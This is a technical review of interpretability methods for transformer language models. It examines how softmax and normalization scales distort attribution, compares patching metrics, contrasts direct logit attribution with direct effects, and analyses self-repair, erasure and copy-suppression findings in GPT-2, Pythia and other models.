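Attribution methods handle saturation differently. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, count it among the weaknesses of raw gradients. Their method carries the target token's unembedding direction backward through the network, so it explains a logit and never differentiates the final softmax. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DELTATRACE*, attribute the log-probability of a whole response to the words in the prompt, but they replace derivatives with secant slopes,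 the measured change in an output divided by that in its input. In the two-component example, the secant slope between $L = 0$ and $L = 4$ is $0.675/4 = 0.169$. Each component receives 0.337, and the two scores add up to the full loss. The method splits the interaction evenly between the components, so the scores do not show it.

### The same problem in psychology, economics and genetics

Psychologists have known for decades that an interaction can depend on the scale of measurement. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, considers a hypothetical memory experiment that tests people in each of two conditions after 5 seconds and after 20 seconds. The probability of a correct response falls faster in one condition. This doesn't necessarily mean that people forget faster in that condition, because response probability is only an indicator of the quality of the information in memory,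 and nobody knows the curve that connects them. Loftus converts the four probabilities to quality with four possible increasing curves. Two preserve the interaction, one removes it, and one reverses it.

If we know only that the curve is increasing, crossover interactions are the only ones we can safely interpret. In a crossover, one factor raises the score at one level of the other factor and lowers it, or leaves it unchanged, at another. Knowing that the curve is S-shaped, as it is for the two-token softmax, does not help, because it bends upward in its lower half and downward in its upper half.

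Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, call an interaction removable if an increasing transformation of the scale can eliminate it. In their example, a driver covering 100 km saves 30 minutes by speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h, but only about 14 minutes by speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h. The speed increases by 10 km/h both times, so starting speed and speeding up interact when we measure hours but not kilometers per hour. They reviewed citations, textbooks, published articles and questionnaire answers, and concluded that experimental psychologists were still generally unaware of the problem 33 years after Loftus described it. Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, point out that two additive effects can produce an interaction when the measure is nonlinear, which closely matches the situation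 in transformers. *The monotonic linear model* (2024) treats removability as a statistically testable hypothesis.

Economists ran into this problem in logit regression, which passes a weighted sum of variables through the same S-shaped curve. Ai and Norton (2003) pointed out that two variables can interact in the predicted probability even if the coefficient on their product is zero. In genetics, two mutations can affect a measured trait non-additively because the trait is a curved function of some hidden quantity to which each mutation adds a fixed amount. Geneticists call this global epistasis, and Otwinowski, McCandlish and Plotkin (2018) developed a way to estimate the curve and the additive effects together.

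Interpretability researchers are in a better position than any of these groups because they know the exact softmax function and can read the logits before it is applied. Loftus exempts such cases from the warning because a researcher who knows the function can convert the data and analyze the underlying quantity.

However, the crossover rule does not hold for a full vocabulary, where the probability of one token depends on more than a single sum. Suppose three tokens start with equal logits. $A$ adds 1 to the correct token and 3 to a competitor, while $B$ subtracts 10 from that competitor. These contributions are all additive in the logits, but they produce a crossover in the correct token's probability. $A$ raises that probability from 0.50 to 0.73 when $B$ is present and lowers it from 0.33 to 0.11 when $B$ is absent.

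### Comparisons of patching metrics

The choice of measure changes which components researchers find. Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested this with activation patching in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. They ran a model on a corrupted prompt, replaced some components' outputs with those from a run on the clean prompt, and measured how far this restored the correct answer.

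Zhang and Nanda looked for where GPT-2 XL recalls facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They restored five neighboring MLP layers at a time and divided the total effect at the last token of the subject's name by the total at the middle tokens. When the corrupted prompt named a different subject, the ratio was 4.33 in probability and 1.22 in logit difference. When they instead added noise to the subject's embeddings, the ratio was 1.74 in probability and 0.77 in logit difference, so the two measures disagreed about which position mattered more.

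Zhang and Nanda also returned to the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, where they could not detect the negative name mover 11.10 using probability. On the corrupted prompts, the original answer had an average probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. Head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, which was below the detection threshold of 0.027. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the starting probability fell to 0.0005 and neither negative name mover was detectable in probability. They could still detect these heads using the logit difference in both cases, so they recommend that metric and generally advise against probability.

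In the same study, restoring 3, 5 or 10 adjacent MLP layers together gave a peak effect 1.40, 1.75 or 1.59 times the sum of the layers' separate effects. These effects were measured in probability, and the softmax alone could produce such an excess. In the example with a base of −4, restoring either component alone raises the probability by 0.101, while restoring both raises it by 0.482. But Zhang and Nanda found an excess of at least 20 percent in most of their settings, which included logit differences, so the softmax is unlikely to explain all of it. They suggest that adjacent layers may compute something jointly, or that restoring a whole window keeps corrupted information from passing through it.

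Heimersheim and Nanda give a mechanistic reason to prefer logits. If we ignore the normalization step, a component that subtracts 1 from the logit of a repeated name always improves the logit difference by 1. Its effect on probability depends on the rest of the model, and they note that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 or by 40 percentage points. Based on experience rather than a controlled comparison, they advise computing several metrics and trusting the logit difference most when the metrics disagree.

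Later work uses both logits and probabilities. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions, reports both. When an answer's probability is already near zero, a component that demotes it may have no visible effect on the probability, but the effect still shows in the logit. Jantsch and colleagues attribute a logit but judge their attributions by how much the correct token's probability changes when they blank out the most important inputs. Two inputs with additive effects on the logit would therefore look redundant or complementary in this evaluation, depending on how confident the model is.

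### Factual recall as a sum

Additive contributions also occur in trained models. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) studied how Pythia-2.8b completes prompts like "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They used 106 prompts covering ten kinds of relation, and extended DLA by splitting each attention head's contribution according to the earlier tokens it came from.

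They found that several mechanisms each raise the correct answer, but none is reliable alone. Subject heads attend to "Colosseum" and promote things associated with it, such as Italy and Rome. They do this regardless of the question, so one still promotes "basketball" when the question is which country Michael Jordan is from. Relation heads attend to "country" and promote many countries, largely regardless of the subject. Mixed heads do both, and the MLPs promote a broad set of answers of the right type. Italy gets the highest total because all of these contributions raise it.

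A simplified version of this example shows what an ablation test would measure. Suppose "Italy", "Rome" and "Spain" are the only tokens and start with equal logits. The subject heads add 3 to Italy and Rome, and the relation heads add 3 to Italy and Spain. The table gives the rounded drop in each measure.

| Measure | Subject heads removed | Relation heads removed | Both removed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
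| Logit of Italy | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Italy minus Rome | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Italy minus Spain | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Probability of Italy | 0.422 | 0.422 | 0.576 | −0.267 |
| Log-probability of Italy | 0.623 | 0.623 | 1.004 | −0.242 |
| Log-odds of Italy against the rest | 2.355 | 2.355 | 3.000 | −1.711 |

In probability and log-probability, the two groups appear to depend on each other. Each group rules out a different competitor, so Italy becomes likely only when both are present. Log-odds removed the interaction when there were two tokens, but they don't here, because the odds of Italy against all other tokens contain a sum of exponentials. Only the logit and the differences between two logits have no interaction.

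Chughtai and colleagues suggest that the softmax makes this strategy easy for a model to use. Slightly promoting a few wrong answers does little harm as long as the contributions to the right answer add up to a large lead. Their evidence for additivity comes mainly from DLA rather than from comparing joint with single ablations. They do not quantify how much each mechanism matters. The relation also sometimes influences where the subject heads attend, so these heads are not entirely independent of it.

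### What a logit difference leaves out

A logit difference compares the answer with a second token, and the choice of that token determines which components appear to matter. In the table, the subject heads have no effect on Italy minus Rome, and the relation heads have no effect on Italy minus Spain, so a study using only one of these differences would miss one group of heads. Chughtai and colleagues criticize Wang and colleagues' work on indirect objects for this reason. Subtracting John's logit from Mary's shows how components of GPT-2 small favor the right name over the wrong one, but not how they favor names over other words.

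Zhang and Nanda see this as an advantage, because a head that raises every name equally is not part of the mechanism for choosing between two names. But the logit difference can leave out a large share of the probability. On the indirect object task, the average logit difference is about 3.5, which *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) converts to a probability ratio of about 33 to 1. If the two names were the only options, the correct one would have a probability of 0.97. Zhang and Nanda measured 0.481, so roughly half of the probability goes to other tokens.

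A logit difference can also improve because a patch breaks the model. If a corrupted prompt makes the model favor the wrong name by 3 logits, a patch that makes all the output logits equal raises the difference from −3 to 0, which looks like recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this and recommend checking the two logits or log-probabilities separately.

### The case for measuring probability

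Training minimizes cross-entropy, so it shaped the components according to their effect on log-probability. The model also chooses the tokens users see according to its probabilities. If removing either of two heads barely changes the output but removing both changes it substantially, the model needs only one of them on that prompt, even if the two never interact internally. Someone who wants to disable a behavior needs to know this, and the logit difference alone does not show it. Heimersheim and Nanda likewise accept accuracy for checking a finished explanation, because whether the model answers correctly is in some sense what researchers care about.

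Chughtai and colleagues give a toy example in which a model decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 to the logit for "true" if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant bias of 1.5 favors "false". For the number 12, the margin (the "true" logit minus the "false" logit) is +0.5. It falls to −0.5 without either one of the circuits and to −1.5 without both. Each circuit is therefore useless without the other when measured by accuracy, even though their effects on the margin add exactly. The accuracy result correctly describes what the model computes, since divisibility by 6 does require both properties. But it doesn't show that one circuit reads the other's output, because their contributions are first combined when the model compares the final logits.

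## Direct logit attribution with the scale frozen and live: how far the two answers differ

Measuring logits instead of probabilities removes the softmax but leaves the division by the normalization scale. To credit one component with part of a logit, a researcher must therefore choose which scale to divide by, if any. Researchers use several conventions, which can give the same vector very different scores.

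### Five scores for one vector

In the earlier example with three constant vectors, components $a$ and $b$ each write $(2,0)$, $e$ writes $(0,3)$, and $w = (10,0)$, so the stream has length 5 and the logit is 8. Here, $e$ is the embedding, $a$ comes from layer 1 and $b$ from layer 2.

| Convention | a | b | e | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw projection, no scale | 20 | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| Frozen scale (DLA) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
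| Live scale (direct effect) | 2.453 | 2.453 | −2 | 2.906 |
| Each component normalized alone | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Gradient averaged along the path | 5.547 | 2.453 | 0 | 8 |

The raw projection, $w \cdot c$, leaves out the final scale. All components at one token position share that scale, so omitting it doesn't change their order or ratios. But the scores are not in logits, and they can't be compared between positions whose residual streams have different norms.

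DLA divides this projection by the frozen scale to give each component's share of the intact logit. The direct effect instead measures how the output would change if that one vector were removed and every other component still wrote the same vector. Direct effects do not add up to the logit because each is computed with all the other components present.

Passing $c$ alone through the final normalization, as if it were the whole stream, is the wrong way to measure the component's contribution, because it divides each vector by its own length and so discards how much the component wrote. A component that wrote $(0.002, 0)$ would also score 10. With LayerNorm, this method also adds the bias $\beta$ once per component instead of once in total. Apart from the effect of the bias, the result still shows which tokens a component favors, because dividing by a positive number does not change their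 order.

The path average follows the stream as each layer adds to it. It multiplies the average gradient over each step by the vector added, which gives exactly the change in the logit. The logit is 0 at $e$, rises to 5.547 when $a$ is added, and reaches 8 when $b$ is added, so $a$ scores 5.547 and $b$ scores 2.453. Each score measures how much a component changed the normalized readout, given what earlier layers had written. Although $a$ and $b$ are identical vectors, $b$ scores lower because the stream already points toward the token when $b$ is added, so swapping their layers would swap their scores.

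Most of the literature uses DLA or the direct effect. The gap between them follows from the earlier ablation formula:

$$\text{DLA} - \text{direct effect} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)(\text{logit} - \text{DLA}).$$

For $a$, this is $0.387 \times 4 = 1.547$, which is the difference between 4 and 2.453.

### The gap in GPT-2 small

Baroni and colleagues measured this gap for every attention head in GPT-2 small. They used 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens from a filtered version of the Pile, a large text collection, and looked at the logit of the correct next token. For a head that writes $c$ into a final stream $r$, with unembedding $W_U$, they computed

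$$\text{DE}(c) = \mathrm{LN}(r)\cdot W_U - \mathrm{LN}(r-c)\cdot W_U, \qquad \text{DLA}(c) = \mathrm{LN}_{\text{cached}}(c)\cdot W_U,$$

where the cached version uses the scale from the intact run. They divided the average size of the disagreement by the average size of the direct effect:

$$\text{error} = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lvert \text{DLA}_i - \text{DE}_i\rvert}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lvert \text{DE}_i\rvert} \times 100\%.$$

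They repeated the measurement on an LN-free model, whose scales they had replaced with constants during fine-tuning, and on a control fine-tuned for the same number of steps with normalization intact.

| Version of GPT-2 small | Error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.07% | 29.92 to 66.10% |
| Fine-tuned control | 57.85% | 38.52 to 74.52% |
| LN-free | 0.00% | 0.00 to 0.00% |

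The zero error follows from the algebra, since DLA and the direct effect differ only in how they treat the scale. This row mainly confirms that the code and the fine-tuned model work as expected. The control shows that fine-tuning alone does not eliminate the gap between DLA and the direct effect. Its error is higher than the original model's, but the two intervals overlap so much that the difference may be noise.

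The size of the error in the original model is unsurprising given the idealized model of 160 equal components, where one component's DLA was about twice its direct effect, an error of about 100 percent.

### Average error and the ranking of heads

Researchers often use DLA to decide which heads to study, so the order of the scores may matter more to them than the values. When the average error is 50 percent, the ranking can be perfect or useless. In this invented example, all three sets of DLA scores have an error of exactly 50 percent.

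| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Head 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| DLA, every score too high by half | 6 | 4.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| DLA, neighbors trade places | 2.75 | 4.25 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| DLA, only one head wrong | 4 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

In GPT-2 small, the scores are unlikely to all be too high by the same proportion. Baroni and colleagues saw no consistent proportional relationship between the size of the disagreement and the size of the direct effect, so they divided the average of one by the average of the other instead of averaging the ratios for individual samples.

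The gap between a head's direct logit attribution (DLA) and its direct effect depends on how much the head lengthens the residual stream and on how large the rest of the logit is, and hardly at all on the head's own contribution. Suppose the logit is 15 and removing either of two heads causes layer normalization to scale up the rest of the stream by 1 percent. The gap is then close to 0.15 logits for both heads. If the first has a DLA of 1, its direct effect is 0.86, so DLA overstates the effect by about 16 percent. If the second has a DLA of 0.1, its direct effect is −0.049, so DLA gets the sign wrong.

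If most heads change the scale by similar amounts, the few with large DLAs should stay at the top of the list, while the signs and order of the many weak heads are unreliable. Weak heads could also account for much of the average error. The main risk to the top of the ranking is a head that writes an unusually long vector, because its frozen and live values differ more than its neighbors' do. We can't tell from the 49 percent figure how common such heads are. A rank correlation, or the error for only the strongest heads, would be more informative here.

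The figure also applies to a single token's logit and may not hold for a logit difference. Adding the same vector to every row of the unembedding changes each logit, and with it the gap between DLA and direct effect, but leaves all probabilities and logit differences unchanged. If two tokens have logits of 15 and 12, the gap for their difference depends on that difference, 3, instead of on 15. The direct effect on the difference may also be smaller, so the relative error could be larger or smaller.

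### A task on which the methods agree

A much smaller test gave a more reassuring result. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", for which it tends to produce a two-digit ending above 32. They traced this behavior to attention heads that find the starting year and to the MLPs in layers 8 to 11, which raise the logits of later years.

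They used the logit lens, which multiplies an intermediate vector by the unembedding, to see what each component writes. They applied no normalization, so their scores are raw projections. Since the missing scale might have misled them, they repeated the analysis for neurons in MLP 10 with path patching. They replaced a neuron's direct input to the logits with its output on a sentence whose starting year ended in 01, then recorded how the logits of all the candidate years changed. They computed the logits before and after patching with the final LayerNorm live.

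The patterns were essentially the same for the three most important neurons and differed only in magnitude. Some difference in magnitude was inevitable because a raw projection is not measured in logits. The results are heatmaps of starting years against candidate end years, with no error figure, so they cannot be compared directly with the 49 percent.

The results are compatible because Hanna and colleagues tested an easier case. MLP 10 has 3,072 neurons, so a single neuron usually contributes much less to the stream's length than a whole head does. Hanna and colleagues replaced each neuron's output instead of deleting it, which leaves most of that length in place. They also chose the neurons with the largest effects on the task and compared patterns across years on the same prompt. A change in scale multiplies all the years' logits by the same factor, so it adds little to the pattern if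 those logits start out close together.

Their experiment also checked directly for spurious interactions by comparing the sum of the top ten neurons' direct effects with the effect of patching all ten at once. The two heatmaps were identical. Neurons in the same MLP do not receive each other's outputs, and the effects were measured on the logits, so any mismatch would have come from the final scale. The scale therefore produced no visible interaction for ten neurons patched with similar outputs, though setting three whole heads to zero would be a harder test.

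### The inert part of the readout direction

The part of a token's readout direction $w$ that lies along the stream has no effect on the logit. Trędowicz and colleagues measured this part in VideoMamba, a video classifier that is not a transformer, and found that its length is 32 to 44 percent of the length of $w$. The rest of $w$ is perpendicular to this part, so it has 90 to 95 percent of the original length.

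They also derived the length of the inert part, which is the logit (without its constant) divided by the square root of the stream's dimension. This length therefore grows with the logit of the class being explained. The same formula holds for any model that ends in RMSNorm and an unembedding, but the percentages depend on the sizes of the logits and $w$, so they do not apply to language models.

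The team then tested whether the choice of direction matters in practice. They restored parts of a video in order of their attribution scores, then deleted parts in the same order, and scored each method by the gap between the two resulting curves. A larger gap means the method has found regions the classifier relies on. The table gives the results on two video collections, with all regions and frames ranked together.

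| Readout direction | Something-Something v2 | Kinetics-400 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier weights, as in DLA | 0.373 | 0.414 |
| Gradient at the final stream | 0.384 | 0.439 |
| Gradient averaged along the path | 0.390 | 0.452 |

The path average did best, beating the plain classifier weights by 5 and 9 percent. In rankings of whole frames alone on Something-Something v2, the classifier weights did marginally better (0.156 against 0.154). A direction that is more than 30 percent inert still produced a fairly good ranking, which again suggests that DLA's rankings are more reliable than its values.

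The path average and the final gradient differ most for early blocks. The cosine between the two directions was 0.938 at the first block and 0.9997 at the last. The final gradient's scores added up to only 24 to 35 percent of the plain sum. The path averages matched the change in the normalized logit with a median relative error below one part in a million.

### Comparing two prompts

A frozen scale comes from one run, so a comparison of DLA scores between two prompts involves two different frozen scales. Let $n_1$ and $n_2$ be a component's raw projections on the two prompts and $S_1$ and $S_2$ the scales. Its DLA changes by

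$$\frac{n_2}{S_2} - \frac{n_1}{S_1} = \frac{n_2 - n_1}{S_2} + n_1\left(\frac{1}{S_2} - \frac{1}{S_1}\right).$$

The last term can be nonzero even if the component writes the same vector on both prompts. A component that writes $(2,0)$ has a DLA of 4 when the stream's length is 5, and 5 when the length is 4. A researcher who looked only at the scores would conclude that the component had responded to the change of prompt.

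*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) uses such a comparison on prompts that list sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" and "bar", and have the model label a final sentence. It measures the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label, in nats. It splits the margin into contributions from the embedding, heads and MLPs, dividing each by the scale of its own run. The contributions reproduced the model's margin with a mean error of 0.045 nats in Qwen3-4B and 0.048 in SmolLM3-3B.

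In Qwen3-4B, the margin averaged 0.68 nats with twelve examples in the prompt. Changing the class of the final sentence moved it by −1.33.

| Part of Qwen3-4B | Contribution on the original prompts | Change after the class flip |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, layers 21–29 | +0.14 | −0.36 |
| Attention, layers 30–35 | +0.66 | −1.12 |
| Late MLPs | −0.11 | +0.25 |
| Whole margin | +0.68 | −1.33 |

Each prompt's contributions add up to its own margin whatever the two scales are, so the differences between prompts add up to the change in margin. A small reconstruction error therefore can't rule out scale effects in the changes. Still, the scale is unlikely to alter the main result. A 10 percent difference in $1/S$ between the two prompts would account for only about 0.07 nats of the change in layers 30–35, and the scales are probably closer than that because the prompts in each pair are nearly identical.

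The risk is greater for individual heads and for less similar prompts. It takes 46 heads to account for 80 percent of the swing, and no head writes more than 0.2 nats directly, so small errors could change many of their ranks. Dividing both runs by a common scale prevents this. The scores then no longer add up to the change in the margin, and the remainder has to be listed separately as the effect of the change in scale.

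From the direct contributions, Gao and Gao also predicted that replacing the outputs of seven late heads with averages would reduce the margin by 0.3 to 0.5 nats. The margin fell by 0.16 nats, with a 95 percent interval from a loss of 0.56 to a gain of 0.24. They call this weak support. A live scale would produce a smaller loss than DLA predicts, but reactions in later components or chance could also explain the difference.

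### Components that are normalized before the sum

Some newer architectures make DLA harder to define. Models in the Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 families also normalize the output of each attention layer and MLP before adding it to the residual stream. Suppose the heads in a layer produce $o_1, \dots, o_H$. The layer then writes

$$\gamma \odot \frac{o_1 + \dots + o_H}{T},$$

where $T$ is the root-mean-square size of the summed head outputs. Every head in the layer affects $T$, so removing one head changes what the others add to the stream. Two heads that run in parallel and cannot read each other can therefore interact even if we freeze the final scale.

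DLA for such a head needs both frozen scales, $T$ and the final $S$, as well as the gain $\gamma$, which can change the vector's direction. The direct effect becomes ambiguous because the head can be removed in two ways. Subtracting its share from the final stream leaves $T$ unchanged, but removing it inside its layer recomputes $T$ and rescales the other heads' outputs.

Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, applied a direct score to newer members of both families, Gemma 3 and OLMo 3.1, and to Qwen3. They looked for heads that retrieve an answer from a long text when the answer does not appear there word for word. Their score projects each head's output onto the answer token's unembedding direction and subtracts the part that comes from irrelevant passages. The formula omits the normalization scale, and they averaged the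 scores over many answers without adjusting for the prompt, so an answer whose final residual stream has a large norm can count for more than its share of the logit justifies.

The highest-scoring heads were still important as a group. Disabling the top 50 in Qwen3-8B reduced the text overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 0.401 to 0.000, while disabling heads chosen by the best earlier method left it at 0.292. But the top ten shared only two heads with activation patching's top ten in Qwen3-8B, and three in Gemma-3-12B. Gema and colleagues therefore treat the heads on their list as important collectively. The two rankings may differ partly because of the missing scales and partly because activation patching includes a head's effects on later components.

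### Outputs that later components erase

Freezing or recomputing the scale changes the number we divide a component's output by. Neither choice accounts for later components that use that output, because DLA and the direct effect both hold those components' outputs fixed. In the greater-than task, for example, Hanna and colleagues found that patching MLP 8's direct path to the logits lowered performance by 14 percent, while patching its paths through later MLPs lowered it by 39 percent. For MLP 10, the figures were 56 and 16 percent. A direct score therefore captures most of MLP 10's effect but misses most of MLP 8's.

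A component's direct score can also include a contribution that later components cancel. Dao, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found such a case in gelu-4l, a four-layer transformer. Head 2 in layer 0 writes a vector that stays in the residual stream through layer 1, and then six heads in layer 2 remove most of it. Over 300 texts, the median of their combined output along the original vector was −0.903 times that vector, so they erased about 90 percent of it.

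To check that the six heads were responding to the vector, the team subtracted it from the input that determines what layer 2's heads write. Every other component still received it. The erasure largely stopped, leaving much of the vector in the residual stream after layer 2.

They then chose four prompts on which head 0.2 has a high DLA for the correct token. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". When they fed the head unrelated text of the same length, its DLA hardly changed. For four other heads with high scores on these prompts, the same replacement changed the DLA greatly. Head 0.2 appears to carry information about position, and its fixed output happens to align with the unembedding directions of the four tokens. Its DLA looks like evidence that it helps to choose "bottom", even though its output would be much the same after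 any other text.

The DLAs of the erasing heads contain the opposite contribution, so the total over all components is still correct. Across about 30,000 token positions, the DLA of head 0.2 and the combined DLA of the six heads had a correlation of only −0.159, because part of those heads' output does not depend on head 0.2. For the part that does, the correlation was −0.716. Dao and colleagues note that perfect erasure would give −1.

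Suppose a head adds 2 to a logit difference and later heads respond by subtracting 1.8. Removing the first head lowers the logit difference by only 0.2, because the later heads then have nothing to erase. Direct logit attribution and a frozen-scale direct effect both give 2. The shortfall of 1.8 counts as self-repair, although no backup has taken over. Removing only the erasing heads raises the logit difference by 1.8, and removing them together with the first head lowers it by 0.2. Counting drops as positive, the interaction is $0.2 - (0.2 - 1.8) = +1.8$. Freezing every normalization scale would leave it at +1.8, because the later heads actually read the first head's output.

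## How much self-repair comes from the final rescaling

Removing a component often lowers the logit by less than its direct logit attribution (DLA). Later components may write something different, like the erasing heads that had nothing left to erase, or the final normalization may divide by a smaller scale, which amplifies whatever remains. Early measurements of self-repair captured only the change in later components.

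### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla language model, which ends in RMSNorm. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and tracked the logit of the token the model ranked first. They measured each layer's importance both by its DLA, with the final scale frozen, and by how much the logit dropped under resample ablation, averaged over outputs from 15 other prompts, with the scale live.

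They expected ablating a layer to lower the top token's logit by at least the layer's DLA, because ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also deprive later layers of information. For most prompts and layers, the logit fell by less than that. To find out why, they ablated one layer at a time and recomputed the DLA of every other layer. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Some late MLPs that normally lower the top token's logit also lowered it by less after the ablation.

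Together, these changes restored about 70 percent of the lost logit in the middle layers, where the effect was strongest. DeepMind trained the model without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation that Wang and colleagues suggested for backup heads.

The 70 percent does not include the effect of the final rescaling. McGrath and colleagues state that layers before the ablated one keep the same DLA, which is true only if the scale comes from the intact run. They also sum changes over later layers only, whereas a shorter residual stream would amplify the contributions of earlier layers too. Rescaling may therefore explain part of the gap between their two measures of importance. The scales inside the network were still recomputed after the ablation, so a later layer could have responded partly to a change in the length of its input.

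### Dividing self-repair between heads, MLPs and the scale

Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads instead of whole layers, and used ordinary text from the Pile instead of factual prompts. They tested seven models: three Pythia models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters, GPT-2 small, medium and large, and Llama-7B. They ran a million tokens through most models and fewer through GPT-2 large and Llama-7B. Most heads contribute noticeably to the correct prediction on only a few tokens, so the main averages cover the 2 percent of tokens on which each head's DLA was highest.

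Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Heads 22.11 and 20.6 in Pythia-410M were partly repaired on average, but the results for individual tokens were widely scattered. For head 20.14 in the same model, the DLA had no clear relation to the loss. On some tokens the repair exceeded the head's DLA, so removing the head improved the prediction.

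To locate the repair, Rushing and Nanda added up the changes in DLA of all later heads, then those of all later MLPs, using the intact run's scale throughout. They attributed the remainder to the final scale:

$$\text{self-repair} = \sum_{\text{later heads}} \Delta\text{DLA} + \sum_{\text{later MLPs}} \Delta\text{DLA} + \text{remainder}.$$

Here is an invented example for a head with a DLA of 1.

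| Step | Logit of the correct token |
|---|---|
| Intact model | 12.00 |
| Subtract the head's DLA | 11.00 |
| Add the change in later heads (+0.10) | 11.10 |
| Add the change in later MLPs (+0.25) | 11.35 |
| Multiply by 1.02 for the shorter stream | 11.58 |

The logit falls by 0.42 instead of 1, so the self-repair is 0.58. The final rescaling accounts for 0.23 of this and the later components for the other 0.35.

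This method shows where the logit changed, but not always why. If later MLPs respond to an ablation by writing shorter vectors, they shorten the stream further, and the remainder includes that effect. A later head's output may also change only because the normalization scale at its input changed. The method counts this as repair by the head, even if the head read nothing that the ablated component wrote.

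### The last layer of a parallel model

In the Pythia models, attention and the MLP run in parallel, so no component runs after a last-layer head, and any self-repair when that head is ablated must come from the scale of the final normalization. In GPT-2 and Llama, the last MLP takes the output of the last attention layer as input, so it can also compensate for an ablated head.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in the last layer of Pythia-1B even when they averaged over all one million tokens. This fits their direct measurements of the scale when they ablated head 11.2 of Pythia-160M. On the tokens with the highest DLA, the scale shrank 90.66% of the time under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

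These percentages give the direction of the change but not its size, which was usually a few percent. They also come from one favorable head, on tokens where the stream was especially likely to shrink.

A rescaling of a few percent can still reverse a head's apparent role. For another last-layer head in Pythia-160M, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head's DLA was positive. By the ablation formula, if the intact logit is 10 and removing a last-layer head shrinks the stream by 5 percent, the logit rises whenever the head's DLA is below 0.5.

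### What the 30 percent figure measures

Rushing and Nanda summarize the effect of the scale as "around 30%". They calculate this figure by dividing the repair from the scale by the head's DLA, but their introduction and discussion call it a share of self-repair, which can be a very different number. In the invented example, the scale restores 23 percent of the head's DLA but accounts for 39 percent of the self-repair.

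They also clipped each token's ratio to between 0 and 100 percent before averaging. Without the clipping and the restriction to high-DLA tokens, some heads had averages of thousands of percent, positive or negative, because many DLAs are close to zero. But clipping changes what the average means, as these three invented sets of ten tokens show.

| Repair from the scale, as a share of DLA | Plain average | Capped average |
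|---|---|---|
| 30% on all ten tokens | 30% | 30% |
| 300% on three tokens, 0% on seven | 90% | 30% |
| 60% on five tokens, −60% on five | 0% | 30% |

In the last set, the scale repairs nothing on average, but the capped figure is still 30 percent because the cap turns negative values into zero. Rushing and Nanda note that their figure could partly mean the repair from the scale exceeds the head's whole DLA in 30 percent of cases. They advise treating their figure as a sign that the effect exists, not as a precise measurement.

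Their uncapped averages in logits are better evidence that the scale contributes on balance, and show a substantial effect in the later layers of the six Pythia and GPT-2 models they cover. The size is also plausible, because for a head with a DLA of 1 and an intact logit of 10, the stream needs to shrink by only about 3 percent to restore 30 percent of the DLA.

Rescaling can hide much of each head's contribution while adding almost nothing to the interaction between two heads, as in the idealized model of 160 equal components. The scale's share of self-repair is therefore not an estimate of its share of the interaction between two components.

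### Neurons that stop erasing

Some self-repair comes from later components that normally read the removed output. Like the erasing heads in gelu-4l, MLP neurons can stop counteracting a contribution once it is removed, which Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure.

The researchers ablated head 10.11 in Pythia-160M to see whether neurons in the final MLP, one layer later, would then erase less of the correct logit. For each of the tokens on which that MLP repaired the most, they picked the neuron whose contribution to the correct logit rose most. On most of these tokens, the neuron lowered the correct logit in the intact model and lowered it by less after the ablation. The MLP as a whole usually raised the correct logit, so the erasing neurons would be easy to miss in a study of whole layers.

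A few neurons often accounted for a large part of the repair. When head 30.8 of Llama-7B was ablated, the strongest of the 11,008 neurons in the final MLP restored at least a tenth of the head's DLA on more than 40 percent of the selected tokens. But the strongest neuron differed from text to text. In the Pythia-160M experiment, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16 percent of tokens.

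Choosing the largest changes among thousands of neurons also makes repair look more concentrated than it is. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 40 percent of the neurons in the layer change slightly after an ablation, and that many of these changes cancel out. The largest positive changes can therefore add up to more than the layer's total repair. They give no overall percentage for anti-erasure to compare with the figure for the scale.

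### Copy suppression

Attention heads can also stop opposing a prediction. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) explain how this works in head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers in the indirect object task. If earlier components predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that occurrence and lowers the word's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it suppresses a second "love", which makes "war" more likely. An ablation that kept only this behavior preserved 76.9 percent of the head's effect on ordinary text.

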